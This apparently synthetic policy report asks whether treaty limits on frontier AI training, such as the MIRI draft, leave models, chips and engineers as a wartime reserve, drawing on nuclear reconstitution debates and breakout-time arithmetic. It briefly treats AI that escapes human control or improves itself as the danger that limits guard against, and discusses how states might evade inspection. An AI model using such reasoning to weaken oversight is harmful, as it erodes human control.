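# Whether Peacetime Limits on Frontier AI Leave Capability Available for War

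## What a limit on frontier AI stops and what it leaves in place

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers, politicians and lately some AI companies have proposed limits on its development, mostly because they fear systems that people could not control. These peacetime limits seldom cover everything. A ban on training new models, for example, may leave existing models, the computers that run them and the people who built them in place. States at war might want all of these, which raises the questions of how much military capability a peacetime limit removes and whether what remains makes the limit easier to accept or easier to break.

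Suppose two rival powers agree to stop training models larger than those they already have. Both sides admit inspectors and comply, and their companies go on selling access to the old models. Three years later, a territorial dispute brings the two close to war. Neither has a better model than on the day of signing, but each still has the files that contain its best models, data centres full of chips, engineers who remember the last big training run, and perhaps a chip factory. Some of this would be useful in the first week of fighting, and some only after months or years of work. This report calls all of it the reserve, meaning the capability that a limit leaves for a state to use or restore in war. The example assumes a mutual freeze, which is a limit that every serious competitor keeps, so that none advances while it lasts.

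As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement caps the training of frontier AI, so the limit considered here is hypothetical. The September summit between the United States and China produced a channel for AI incidents and a promise of further talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and President Trump said afterwards that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The principles listed in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* cover control, transparency, independent verification and shared benefits, but do not include a ceiling on training. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass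 human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September training pause as a reason for common rules.

### How a frontier model is made and run

A frontier model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers start with weights that are close to random and have the model predict the next piece of its training data, which is at first mostly text. They compare the prediction with what actually follows, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model has picked up general patterns of language, code and reasoning. In post-training, developers train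 the same model further on narrower material, such as worked problems, or with rewards for good answers.

Training makes or improves a model. Inference is the process of running it, in which chips use the model's weights to calculate an answer to a question. Inference needs the weights, suitable software and enough chips, but not the training data or the researchers. A state that kept only the weights and a data centre could go on using its best model, though it would struggle to make a better one.

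Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and also the chips that supply it. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this total from FLOPS with a capital S, the operations a machine performs per second. The two are easy to confuse, and a simple product connects them:

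total FLOP = number of chips × FLOPS per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

The computing power of AI chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In the low-precision number format common in AI work, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen H100s running at half that speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. In theory, a data centre with 100,000 of them running at the same speed would reach 10^24 in under three hours. This difference matters because most limits restrict what people do with large data centres but leave the data centres in place.

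The remaining ingredient is better algorithms, which extract more capability from the same compute. By one estimate, the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold over the three years of the case. If research had continued at its old pace while the ceiling on training stayed fixed, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the third year could have matched one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

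### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the fullest published text of a limit, written as a treaty between the United States and China that other states would join. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long argued against building superhuman AI under present conditions. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team did not design it around a wartime reserve, so it is a fair test of how much reserve a strict limit leaves.

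The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report it beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Models that predate the agreement face a tighter limit, because any further training of them counts as post-training, which is capped at 10^23 FLOP. A party could therefore adapt an old model to new tasks within limits but could not rebuild it into something much stronger.

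The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared facilities, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Large data centres may stay where they are and remain privately owned. Their owners may run existing models on them, and chip production may continue under supervision. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars is still allowed, and the draft's technical body may exempt such projects from the ceilings.

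Many existing models were trained with more compute than the MIRI draft's ceiling would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of that year, and MIRI's *Summary* counts about 30 above 10^25. All of these would stay in use. The reserve under the draft would thus contain models that no party could lawfully train again, even to replace lost weights.

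### Four kinds of limit

Proposals differ in what they restrict. A cap on training, such as the MIRI thresholds, restricts only the making of larger models. It keeps new and stronger weights out of the reserve but doesn't remove any already there. A cap also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of capability to judge how much less effective it has become.

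Controls on chips include export bans, limits on how many chips factories may produce, registers of who owns them, and devices built into the chip, such as one that caps the FLOP it will perform or one that stops it working without a licence. Their effect on the reserve varies widely. An export ban shrinks the reserve of the state that cannot buy, but not the seller's. Monitoring as in the MIRI draft leaves the chips running but restricts the jobs they do. One method, described by Scher and colleagues, is to connect the chips with low-bandwidth cables. A data centre wired that way can run existing models but can hardly train new ones, because training with 2025 algorithms needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. Where inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, though the chips still exist.

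Consolidation would also let each of the two rivals in the case know where the other's computing reserve was, because each party must file a register of its clusters, with locations and quantities, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to watch and, if a party breaks the agreement, easier to disable. Knowing the locations would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone drawing up a list of targets.

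Knowledge controls restrict doing, publishing or sharing certain research. The MIRI draft applies them to better methods for training general-purpose models, to training spread across many small sites, and to the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Some of this research could continue under supervision, with the results open to the agreement's technical body. No party could conduct, fund, teach or publish the rest. Without such a rule, research would still produce the factor of 27 from the case, despite the cap. The controls affect people and methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. These people would still have their skills when the agreement was signed, but some of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and which written instructions do not fully convey. A long ban would end that practice.

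A restriction on release or use governs who may have a model or what they may do with it, and leaves every component intact. The closest thing the two leading powers have to a limit on AI is a restriction on use. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. Rules on release have a more lasting effect on who holds the reserve, because any state can copy a model's weights once a developer has published them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can then prevent the weights from being used.

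The table shows how each kind of limit, taken alone, affects the five components of the reserve.

| Component | Cap on training | Controls on chips | Restrictions on research | Restrictions on release or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Old ones stay; larger new ones barred | Stay, but running them at scale may need permitted chips | Stay; better methods for new ones barred | Stay; fewer holders or fewer permitted uses |
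| Chips and data centres | Stay | Registered, monitored, switched off or denied to some buyers | Stay; better designs barred | Stay |
| Data | Stays and can grow | Stays | Stays; new ways of preparing it may be barred | Stays |
| People and methods | Stay; no practice on the largest runs | Stay; less hardware to practise on | Barred work stops; skill may fade | Stay |
| Chip factories | Stay | Monitored; output may be capped | Stay; better processes barred | Stay |

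The MIRI draft combines the first three columns, and still no row is empty.

### Ready stock and reconstitution

Some of what a limit leaves in place is more useful at short notice than the rest. Ready stock is the part of the reserve that can be used at once, such as a stored model with chips to run it. Reconstitution means restoring a capability that was halted, dismantled or never completed, for example by restarting a cancelled training run or reopening a chip line. The same object can be ready stock for one purpose and an input to reconstitution for another. In the case, a data centre that already serves an old model to civilian customers is ready stock if the army wants that model, which it could use perhaps within days. If the army wants a stronger model, it also needs fast cabling, prepared data and a team able to manage a very large training run.

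Breakout time is the time between deciding to abandon a limit and acquiring the forbidden capability. It depends heavily on how much hardware the limit leaves. Scher and colleagues raise the objection that the chips their own plan preserves might make breakout too quick. They write that if the parties decommissioned the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They keep the chips because running today's models has large benefits and because they think monitoring can be sufficient. Under their plan, the United States and China could also jointly cap yearly chip production, so that no party builds up spare capacity and then withdraws. The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues measure breakout up to superintelligence, but a state on the edge of war might settle for one more generation of ordinary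 models, which would probably take less time.

How much capability a freeze leaves ready for use also depends on when it begins. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues left inference largely unrestricted because, they wrote, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for inference alone to bring superintelligence much closer. They also warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. By November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was writing that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A freeze signed now would therefore leave more capable models in place than one signed in 2025, with a weaker case for leaving their use unrestricted.

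This leads to three views of the reserve. The first is that a reserve is compatible with a limit, because the rule can bind in peacetime and lapse in war without failing at its peacetime purpose. This claim is called separability here. The second is that a reserve defeats the limit, because a state could use any capability it can deploy quickly in war to break out of the limit in peacetime, and its rival knows this. Proponents of the third view doubt that there would be a mutual freeze, and argue that limits weaken only the states that keep them, because their stored models grow old while a competitor goes on training.

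## The view that a limit can leave a reserve for war

Supporters of separability argue that governments are more likely to sign a limit that leaves each side a reserve. A state that thinks war is possible won't give up the means of surviving one, so it would probably refuse a limit that left it nothing to fall back on. Supporters add that the reserve also protects the limit, because a state tempted to cheat must expect its rivals to resume as well and catch up before it gains from cheating. In the example of the two rivals, each would keep to the training ceiling partly because the other could soon start a bigger run of its own.

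Nuclear strategists worked out both halves of this argument long before anyone drafted a limit on AI. They asked how a country could safely give up its bombs when a rival might hide a few or build new ones. Christopher Ford, a former American special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), though he doubts much of what he describes. The report, an American plan, would have given all dangerous nuclear plants to an international authority. Because the authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, the report proposed spreading the plants among the powers, so that any government that seized those on its soil would expect others to do the same.

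Herman Kahn, a nuclear war strategist, argued that a country able to mobilise quickly could more safely sign an agreement with some weaknesses, because it could respond to a violation with its own build-up.

### Schell's deterrence without weapons

The American writer Jonathan Schell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, an idea he thought held almost no interest for the world. He argued that states without nuclear weapons could still deter one another, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. In the words that Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." If one state broke an abolition agreement and built an arsenal, the states it threatened would build their own, and the world would return to something like the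 Cold War balance of terror. The violator would gain no lasting advantage, so a government that foresaw this would have little reason to break the agreement.

Schell relied on preparation as well as knowledge. His agreement would permit and regulate extensive preparations for making nuclear arms, and the main powers would stay at a defined state of readiness. It would also allow defences against the small, untested force that a cheater might assemble in secret. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* describes the plan as a freeze at existing levels, then abolition, then the defences.

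The time needed to rearm serves two purposes in this scheme. McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition*, recalls Schell's observation, in his previous book, that taking warheads off their launchers delays annihilation by the time it takes to put them back, and that dismantling them adds the time it takes to rebuild them. *The Abolition* also presents rearming within that interval as a way out for governments if the agreement fails. These purposes conflict, because a longer interval gives diplomats more time to stop a war but leaves a threatened state waiting longer for protection. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books in October 1984 put the interval Schell hoped for at about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that no country that had got rid of all its weapons could rearm that fast, but he gave no figure.

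Schell later put less weight on planned rearmament. In 2010, in The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, he still held that deterrence would not vanish with the last weapon, but he thought that conventional forces would be enough against a cheater and that nobody needed elaborate schemes for rebuilding. He had been less confident about great powers in *The Power of Abolition* (2009), where he considered a violation by Russia and concluded that other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. The 2009 passage is more relevant to a freeze between the two leading AI powers, since either possible cheater would be a great power.

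### Mazarr's virtual arsenals

Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, proposed a less drastic plan in the 1990s, for virtual nuclear arsenals. States would partly dismantle every weapon, for instance by storing the warheads apart from the missiles. They would keep the missiles, guidance sets, fissile material and warheads, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. The threat to reassemble them would still serve some of the core purposes of a nuclear force, so a government would have less to fear from signing. But no weapon would normally be ready for use, and Mazarr hoped that this would make nuclear arms marginal in world politics.

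Mazarr's stored parts are close to ready stock, while Schell's factories and blueprints are a means of reconstitution. Other proposals fell in between. A 1993 RAND study for the US Air Force described a scenario in which the major powers would keep a small number of weapons and the ability to build many hundreds more, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1990, the defence consultants Ted Gold and Rich Wagner had suggested that a country could develop a weapon to a chosen point short of deployment and hold it there. An AI developer could do much the same by preparing the data, code and chips for a larger training run without starting it.

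### Equal speed, inspection and protection

Both schemes try to shorten the time during which a cheater has the forbidden capability to itself. If the rival starts rebuilding as soon as it notices the violation, simple arithmetic gives the length of that time:

time alone = time to detection + rival's rebuilding time − cheater's rebuilding time

Suppose both sides need six months to rebuild, and one side secretly starts a month before its rival notices and does the same. The cheater then has the rebuilt capability to itself for one month. If the cheater needs only three months and the rival needs nine, that lead grows to seven months. If the cheater can also bomb the rival's plants, the lead may last indefinitely.

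The first requirement is therefore that rivals rebuild at about the same speed. Mazarr wanted to ensure that no state could gain great leverage by assembling a handful of weapons before anyone else. This is hard to arrange because countries differ in industry and skill, and each has a reason to become faster at rebuilding.

Early detection depends on inspectors, who must also check that permitted preparations stay within limits. The RAND study assumed comprehensive and intrusive inspections, and in 2010 Schell called ever stronger inspection essential to a world without nuclear weapons. Political reluctance can lengthen the delay even when inspectors do their job. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, pointed out that Allied inspectors ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars because confirming a violation would have forced their governments into choices they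 did not want. A reserve makes governments more reluctant to confirm a violation, because the proper response would be to rearm.

The means of rebuilding must also survive an attack. Schell insisted on this, and nearly everyone whose work Ford reviews agrees. The physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz thought that deep tunnels could largely solve the problem. Ford objects that a country would have to protect everything from the assembly plants and storage depots to the missiles and communications, because an enemy could stop the rebuilding by disabling any one part. An attacker has to find a patrolling submarine to eliminate a missile on board. If the missile and its warhead are in separate depots, the attacker only has to destroy one or the other.

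Even with all this in place, the first state to rearm might use its weapons before the others caught up. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch weapons as they reassembled them. Ford sees no good reason for that confidence, and the economist Thomas Schelling expected that every crisis in such a world would become a nuclear one.

The deterrent also assumes that states want nuclear weapons mainly to offset those of others. Ford notes that a country afraid of a neighbour's stronger army might prefer a world where everybody has the bomb to one where nobody does, so the threat that others will catch up would not deter it. The assumption looks even weaker for AI, because a better model would be useful to an army and a civilian economy whether or not the enemy had one.

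### Test moratoria and stored warheads

No government has tried Schell's or Mazarr's scheme in full, but several have accepted milder limits that left a reserve. The United States, for example, stopped explosive nuclear tests after September 1992 but kept its existing warheads in service. Under a program called stockpile stewardship, its weapons laboratories inspect ageing warheads, replace parts, and use computer models and experiments short of a nuclear explosion to judge whether the weapons would still work. The government also maintains the ability to test again. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible, said in its plan for fiscal year 2018 that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple test, two to three years for a fully instrumented test, and five years for a test that would help develop a new capability.

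Like a cap on AI training, a moratorium on nuclear tests obstructs new designs and leaves old ones in use. The American experience suggests that a nuclear power can accept such a halt for decades if it trusts its existing weapons. That experience is weaker evidence that readiness deters cheating, because the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by 1992 and had less to gain from another than most of its rivals did. An earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, ended in a burst of new tests.

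Arms treaties left a larger reserve. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, but Taylor points out in *Verified Elimination of Nuclear Warheads* that each side could keep the warheads from those missiles. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 cut deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side. Bukharin writes in *A Breakdown of Breakout* that it did not require either country to destroy the warheads or delivery vehicles it withdrew. New START, signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and deployed launchers at 700. That year, Schell estimated the total arsenals at some 9,000 American and 13,000 Russian warheads, including short-range weapons and warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that about 1,900 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile were in reserve.

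This is partly because warheads are harder to inspect than missiles and bombers, which are large enough to count. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that the methods in past treaties are insufficient for monitoring warheads directly. The United States also kept a reserve deliberately. In 1994 the Clinton administration adopted a policy of "lead and hedge", under which the country would lead in reductions but keep undeployed warheads, and launchers able to carry them, in case relations worsened. The Bush administration kept a reserve against technical faults as well. It hoped to rely more on factories that could produce new warheads and less on stored ones, and the Obama administration took the same position in 2010. In effect, all three governments treated a reserve as a condition of deeper cuts. Ford, who had presented the Bush policy himself, concludes that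 potential weapons can help states to reduce their actual ones.

This is good evidence for the claim about acceptance, since Washington and Moscow signed. It also shows that the reserve made them uneasy. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that the next treaty should include destroying warheads, partly to prevent a rapid buildup, but they never concluded that treaty. Bukharin also warned that neither country should be able to gain an overwhelming advantage by quickly rebuilding its stockpile.

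Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so its ceilings no longer keep stored warheads off missiles. How many warheads the United States and Russia put back depends on each government's decisions and how fast its crews can load them. The reserve of stored warheads had made the limit easier to accept, but it could also let either country exceed the old limit without building new warheads.

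### A version for AI

A related argument in writing on AI concerns how states leave an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO states have signed an agreement with a ceiling on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft, and that some weaker countries have not. He also assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly out of concern for their reputation. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and Finke thinks that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to decide for itself, which is a form of Kahn's point about acceptance.

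Finke worries most that a country outside the agreement will catch up. A country that was well behind could acquire enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and start building a data centre for them. Once the data centre was finished, the country would be roughly level with the leading signatories, and no ceiling would stop it from going further. To give the signatories time to stay ahead, Finke recommends that a state be able to withdraw on four months' notice if it can point to extraordinary events, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. That notice period is at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of them require longer notice, as does the MIRI draft.

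Short notice helps only a signatory that can train a stronger model quickly. Under Finke's timetable, a government that gave notice when construction began would be free of the ceiling at about the time the outsider's data centre opened. If it had scrapped its chips and dispersed its engineers by then, it might need years to train a stronger model, and the outsider would overtake it. Finke doesn't say so, but his reasoning works only if the signatories keep hardware, data and staff nearly ready. He expects models at least as powerful as today's would probably remain in use.

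However, he includes the withdrawal clause largely because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and he would not recommend one if no such country existed. A mutual freeze would remove his main reason for the clause. He also does not discuss war between the signatories or propose a reserve for it. The AI version of separability is therefore a reconstruction that combines his reasoning about exit with Schell's and Mazarr's reasoning about deterrence.

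The argument for this view would be roughly that the danger a limit addresses comes from models more capable than any that now exist. Old models, working data centres and experienced engineers do not produce that danger as long as nobody starts the next large training run. States can therefore keep all of them, use the old models at once if war comes, and threaten to resume training if a rival does. Even if a war ends the limit after ten years, the world will have had ten years to learn how to control stronger systems.

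Much of this reserve would exist without anyone planning it. Ford distinguishes a reserve that a government keeps on purpose from one that comes with ordinary industry, such as the nuclear power stations of a country that has no bomb. Even an unplanned reserve can affect policy. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the US Secretary of State hurried to Tokyo to reassure Japan. In Ford's reading, Japan gained some security from American fears that it might build a bomb. Commercial data centres could have a similar effect under a freeze, since a rival would know that their owners, or their government, could use them for larger training runs.

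The nuclear parallel is weakest on whether the threat to resume is credible. In Schell's scheme, a threatened country that rebuilds its bombs restores a balance the world has already lived through. A country that resumes AI training may restore the military balance, but it also creates a second place where someone could build a system that nobody can control. A government that signed the limit out of fear of such systems would hesitate to carry out its threat, and a cheater might count on that. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote the RAND study, raised a similar doubt about bombs when he wondered which American president would restart production, except under the most extraordinary threat, if doing so would set off a worldwide rush to nuclear arms.

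Whether the reconstruction holds depends mostly on facts about AI and governments. Stored models have to keep enough military value through a long freeze for a state to feel safe with them. Chips and staff have to return to large-scale training within months, and at a similar pace on both sides. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the two countries might not start from equal positions. Inspectors need to notice a forbidden training run early, and enough data centres need to survive the opening of a war for the threat to resume training to be credible. Governments have to obey the limit in peacetime while they hold the means to break it, including in the tense months when they begin to expect a war.

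## The view that a wartime reserve defeats the limit

Critics of the reserve expect a limit to fail once war looks likely, because either side could break out quickly and each would have a reason to start first. If the critics are right, the readiness that makes governments willing to sign a limit also gives them the means to break it and a motive to do so early.

### Schelling's race to rearm

Thomas Schelling took up this problem in 1962, in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and returned to it when several former American statesmen revived the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, remarked that he had found no discussion of what would happen in such a world if a major war broke out. No nuclear weapons existed in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended, and countries that already know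 how to make them would need less time.

Schelling thought it misleading to ask whether a country has the bomb, because a useful answer would be a schedule of how many weapons its government could produce and by when. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, while India, he guessed, might now need a few weeks or less if it kept its staff and materials ready. Disarmament could lengthen such schedules but not eliminate them. He also doubted that inspectors could find everything, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He believed a responsible government would keep some for an emergency and would have to assume that other responsible governments did the same.

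If such governments saw a major war coming, each would expect the others to start building weapons at once and would hurry to build its own. The first to succeed could use its first few bombs on its enemies' nuclear plants and go on building while it demanded their surrender. Or it could threaten to use them unless the enemy let its agents search for laboratories and hidden material. The government that did this would call it self-defence. Schelling therefore expected disarmed powers to keep rearmament plans on a hair trigger, with regular drills and lists of enemy plants to attack, in what he called "a nervous world". This could happen without any government being an aggressor, as long as each feared coming second.

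Herman Kahn, who valued the ability to mobilise quickly, saw the same danger. In a 1960 passage that Ford quotes, he imagined a disarmament agreement breaking down while one side was ahead. That side might feel compelled to perform "a great public service" by halting the arms race before a balance of terror returned, and the surest way to do so was to stop the opponent.

Schelling mentioned a possible way out, in which the rivals would hastily agree to rearm together, each up to a small deterrent force, under the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. A sceptical study of abolition published by Brookings (2012), an American think tank, calls for clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. An AI agreement could likewise permit a fixed number of larger training runs once a party had broken the ceiling. This might reassure a state that had kept its word, but it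 would also allow the runs that the ceiling exists to prevent.

### Ford's critique and the replies to it

As Ford describes it, the sceptics' model is the summer of 1914. Germany's Schlieffen Plan depended on reaching major objectives before Russia finished its slow mobilisation. Once one power began to mobilise, the others felt they had to follow, and an order to mobilise became in practice a decision to go to war.

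Ford expects states that rely on rebuilding to compete in peacetime to be able to rebuild fastest. Kahn gave an example from tank production. The ideal turret for an M-60 tank was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make one. A country preparing for a rapid build-up would do better with a turret made of several pieces that almost any foundry could cast, even if the tank was slightly worse. Former nuclear powers would have similar reasons to choose warheads that crews could assemble quickly, and perhaps to make the parts in advance. An AI developer under a training ceiling might test its software for very large runs one piece at a time and store faster cables. These preparations would all shorten the time needed to break out of the limit, and many of them could be legal.

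A treaty could hardly make all countries equally fast at rearming. Russia remakes its warheads continuously, while the United States builds them in batches and then maintains them, so Russia can probably produce far more plutonium cores in a year. Mazarr worried that dictatorships might rebuild faster than democracies, where legislatures and pressure groups could cause delay. Rearming quickly also takes practice. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, warned that crews who had not recently put warheads on missiles would make more mistakes. Ford adds that the drills needed to prevent those mistakes could set off a real race to rearm if a country held them at a tense moment.

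Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, doubted that unfinished weapons would deter anyone. He recalled a Cold War scenario in which an aggressor seizes Hamburg and stops. By the time the victim has rebuilt its arsenal, it can recover the city only by threatening a nuclear war that would be far worse than losing the city. In a war over a small territory, a reserve that took three months to restore might likewise be ready too late to affect the outcome.

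Defenders of virtual arsenals have answered some of these points. Blair expected a race to unfold gradually, with the first forces to return to alert steadying its later stages. Ford calls this an astonishing concession, because if armed and alert forces calm a crisis, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them. Keith Payne, a defence analyst, argued that missile defences could protect the plants and reduce what a cheater gained from a head start, though he admitted that an uneven spread of defences could make an agreement harder to reach. Others point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which survives although the relevant technology is widespread. Ford replies that the convention has no system of verification or enforcement and that some members quietly keep weapons programmes, so nuclear powers would probably not disarm on such terms.

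Even so, Ford thinks a deliberate reserve might be the least bad option for the former nuclear powers if nuclear weapons were abolished, since ordinary industry leaves a reserve anyway. Critics who want no reserve of AI therefore have to say which models, chips or factories the parties should give up.

### An illustration of the race

The effect of cheating depends on both the cheater's lead over its rival and the time other governments have to stop it. Suppose State A secretly starts to restore a forbidden capability and needs T_A days to finish. State B notices after d days, starts at once and needs T_B days. A's lead is d + T_B − T_A days, as in the earlier formula, and other governments have T_A − d days to intervene before A finishes.

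| A needs | B needs | B notices after | A's lead | Time left to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 120 days | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 40 days | 40 days | 30 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 30 days | 30 days | None: A finished 10 days earlier |
| 40 days | 120 days | 30 days | 110 days | 10 days |
| 40 days | 40 days | 2 days | 2 days | 38 days |

When both states cut their rebuilding time from 120 days to 40, A's lead stays at 30 days, but the time for talks, sanctions or sabotage falls from 90 days to 10. Negotiators could achieve the equal speeds that Mazarr wanted and still leave too little time to prevent a race. Good inspection helps more, because if B notices after two days, A's lead is only two days and 38 days remain to respond.

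A state that worries about losing a war cares most about the lead, so a reserve that lets it respond quickly is valuable. People who fear that an AI system could escape human control need time to intervene. A short lead does little to reassure them, because B's quick response adds to the danger and uses up that time. Scher and colleagues anticipate a version of this tradeoff when they write that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

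The model leaves out a lot. B's government might argue for 15 days before acting, which is longer than the 10 days available in the second row of the table. The number of days before detection can also depend on readiness, since a state that is almost ready has less visible work left to do. The model covers only cases where A really has started, whereas Schelling's race could begin with a false alarm. Finally, a state in the model either has the capability or lacks it. In practice, a training run can produce useful AI models before it ends, and a better one may speed up work on the next, so a 30-day lead could grow.

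### Breakout time as a design target

Negotiators can also start by deciding how much warning they want and then work out what each party may keep. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers followed this approach. It limited Iran's centrifuges, enrichment level and uranium stockpile so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same method to frontier AI. It would cap capability at a level from which even a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or would let someone carry out a biological attack on people. The long margin allows for error. If negotiators aim for three years and overestimate by a factor of three, governments still have a year to react. The same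 error with a one-year margin would leave them four months.

A margin of this size could rule out models that already exist. The proposal estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. It therefore suggests, on what it says is instinct, that developers destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest models that month. Allowing developers fewer chips could achieve some of the same effect. A pause that let each developer keep a stronger model but only half as many chips might have about the same breakout time as one that limited them to a weaker model.

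Deleting models would not remove weights that have already been published, and according to the proposal, the best published models are six to eight months behind the leading ones. If the leading models are one to two years from danger, the published ones are about 18 to 32 months from it at the same pace. So even deleting all the stronger models might not leave a two-year margin, and controls on chips and research would have to make up the difference. Inspectors would also have to confirm that no copy of the deleted weights survived.

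The proposal calls for the permitted level to fall if a better training method leaks. The MIRI draft has a procedure that could do something similar. The head of its technical body may change the training ceilings immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but after 30 days both the United States and China must approve the change. Either country could therefore restore the old ceiling by withholding approval, perhaps because it would soon need models banned under the new one.

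AI that speeds up AI research makes the comparison with Iran less exact. A larger stock of enriched uranium only reduces the work left to do, while a better AI model can also help researchers do the remaining work faster. Suppose there are ten steps to a dangerous system, each taking three-quarters as long as the one before. If a state has completed six and the seventh takes eight months, it is about 22 months from the end. After the eighth step, it is only about eight months away. At a steady eight months per step, it would be 32 months away after the sixth step and 16 after the eighth. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a ceiling that looks far from danger may leave little warning, and why estimates of breakout time are harder to trust for AI than for uranium.

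Another difference is that Iran had no bomb when it signed, whereas the leading AI powers already have powerful models and large stocks of chips. But the supply of new chips is easier to watch than the supply of centrifuge parts. Scher and colleagues point out that one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips.

The most important difference may be political. The Iran deal restricted one country, while stronger countries enforced it and kept their own arsenals. The United States left the deal in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with its one-year margin. In a freeze between the United States and China, each country would be bound by the limit and mainly responsible for enforcing it on the other.

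### Locks, foreign sites and the terms of withdrawal

The MIRI draft takes a middle course by keeping the chips and relying on verification and enforcement to make up for a short breakout time. Scher and colleagues expect these measures to be enough to stop "rogue states", which is a weaker claim than saying they would stop the United States or China.

A rival would probably detect a large project quickly. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size, though clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. A state in a hurry might instead expel the inspectors and openly use the chips in its declared data centres, and its rival would know the same day. The rival would then have almost all of the state's rebuilding time to intervene, but inspection does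 not lengthen that time.

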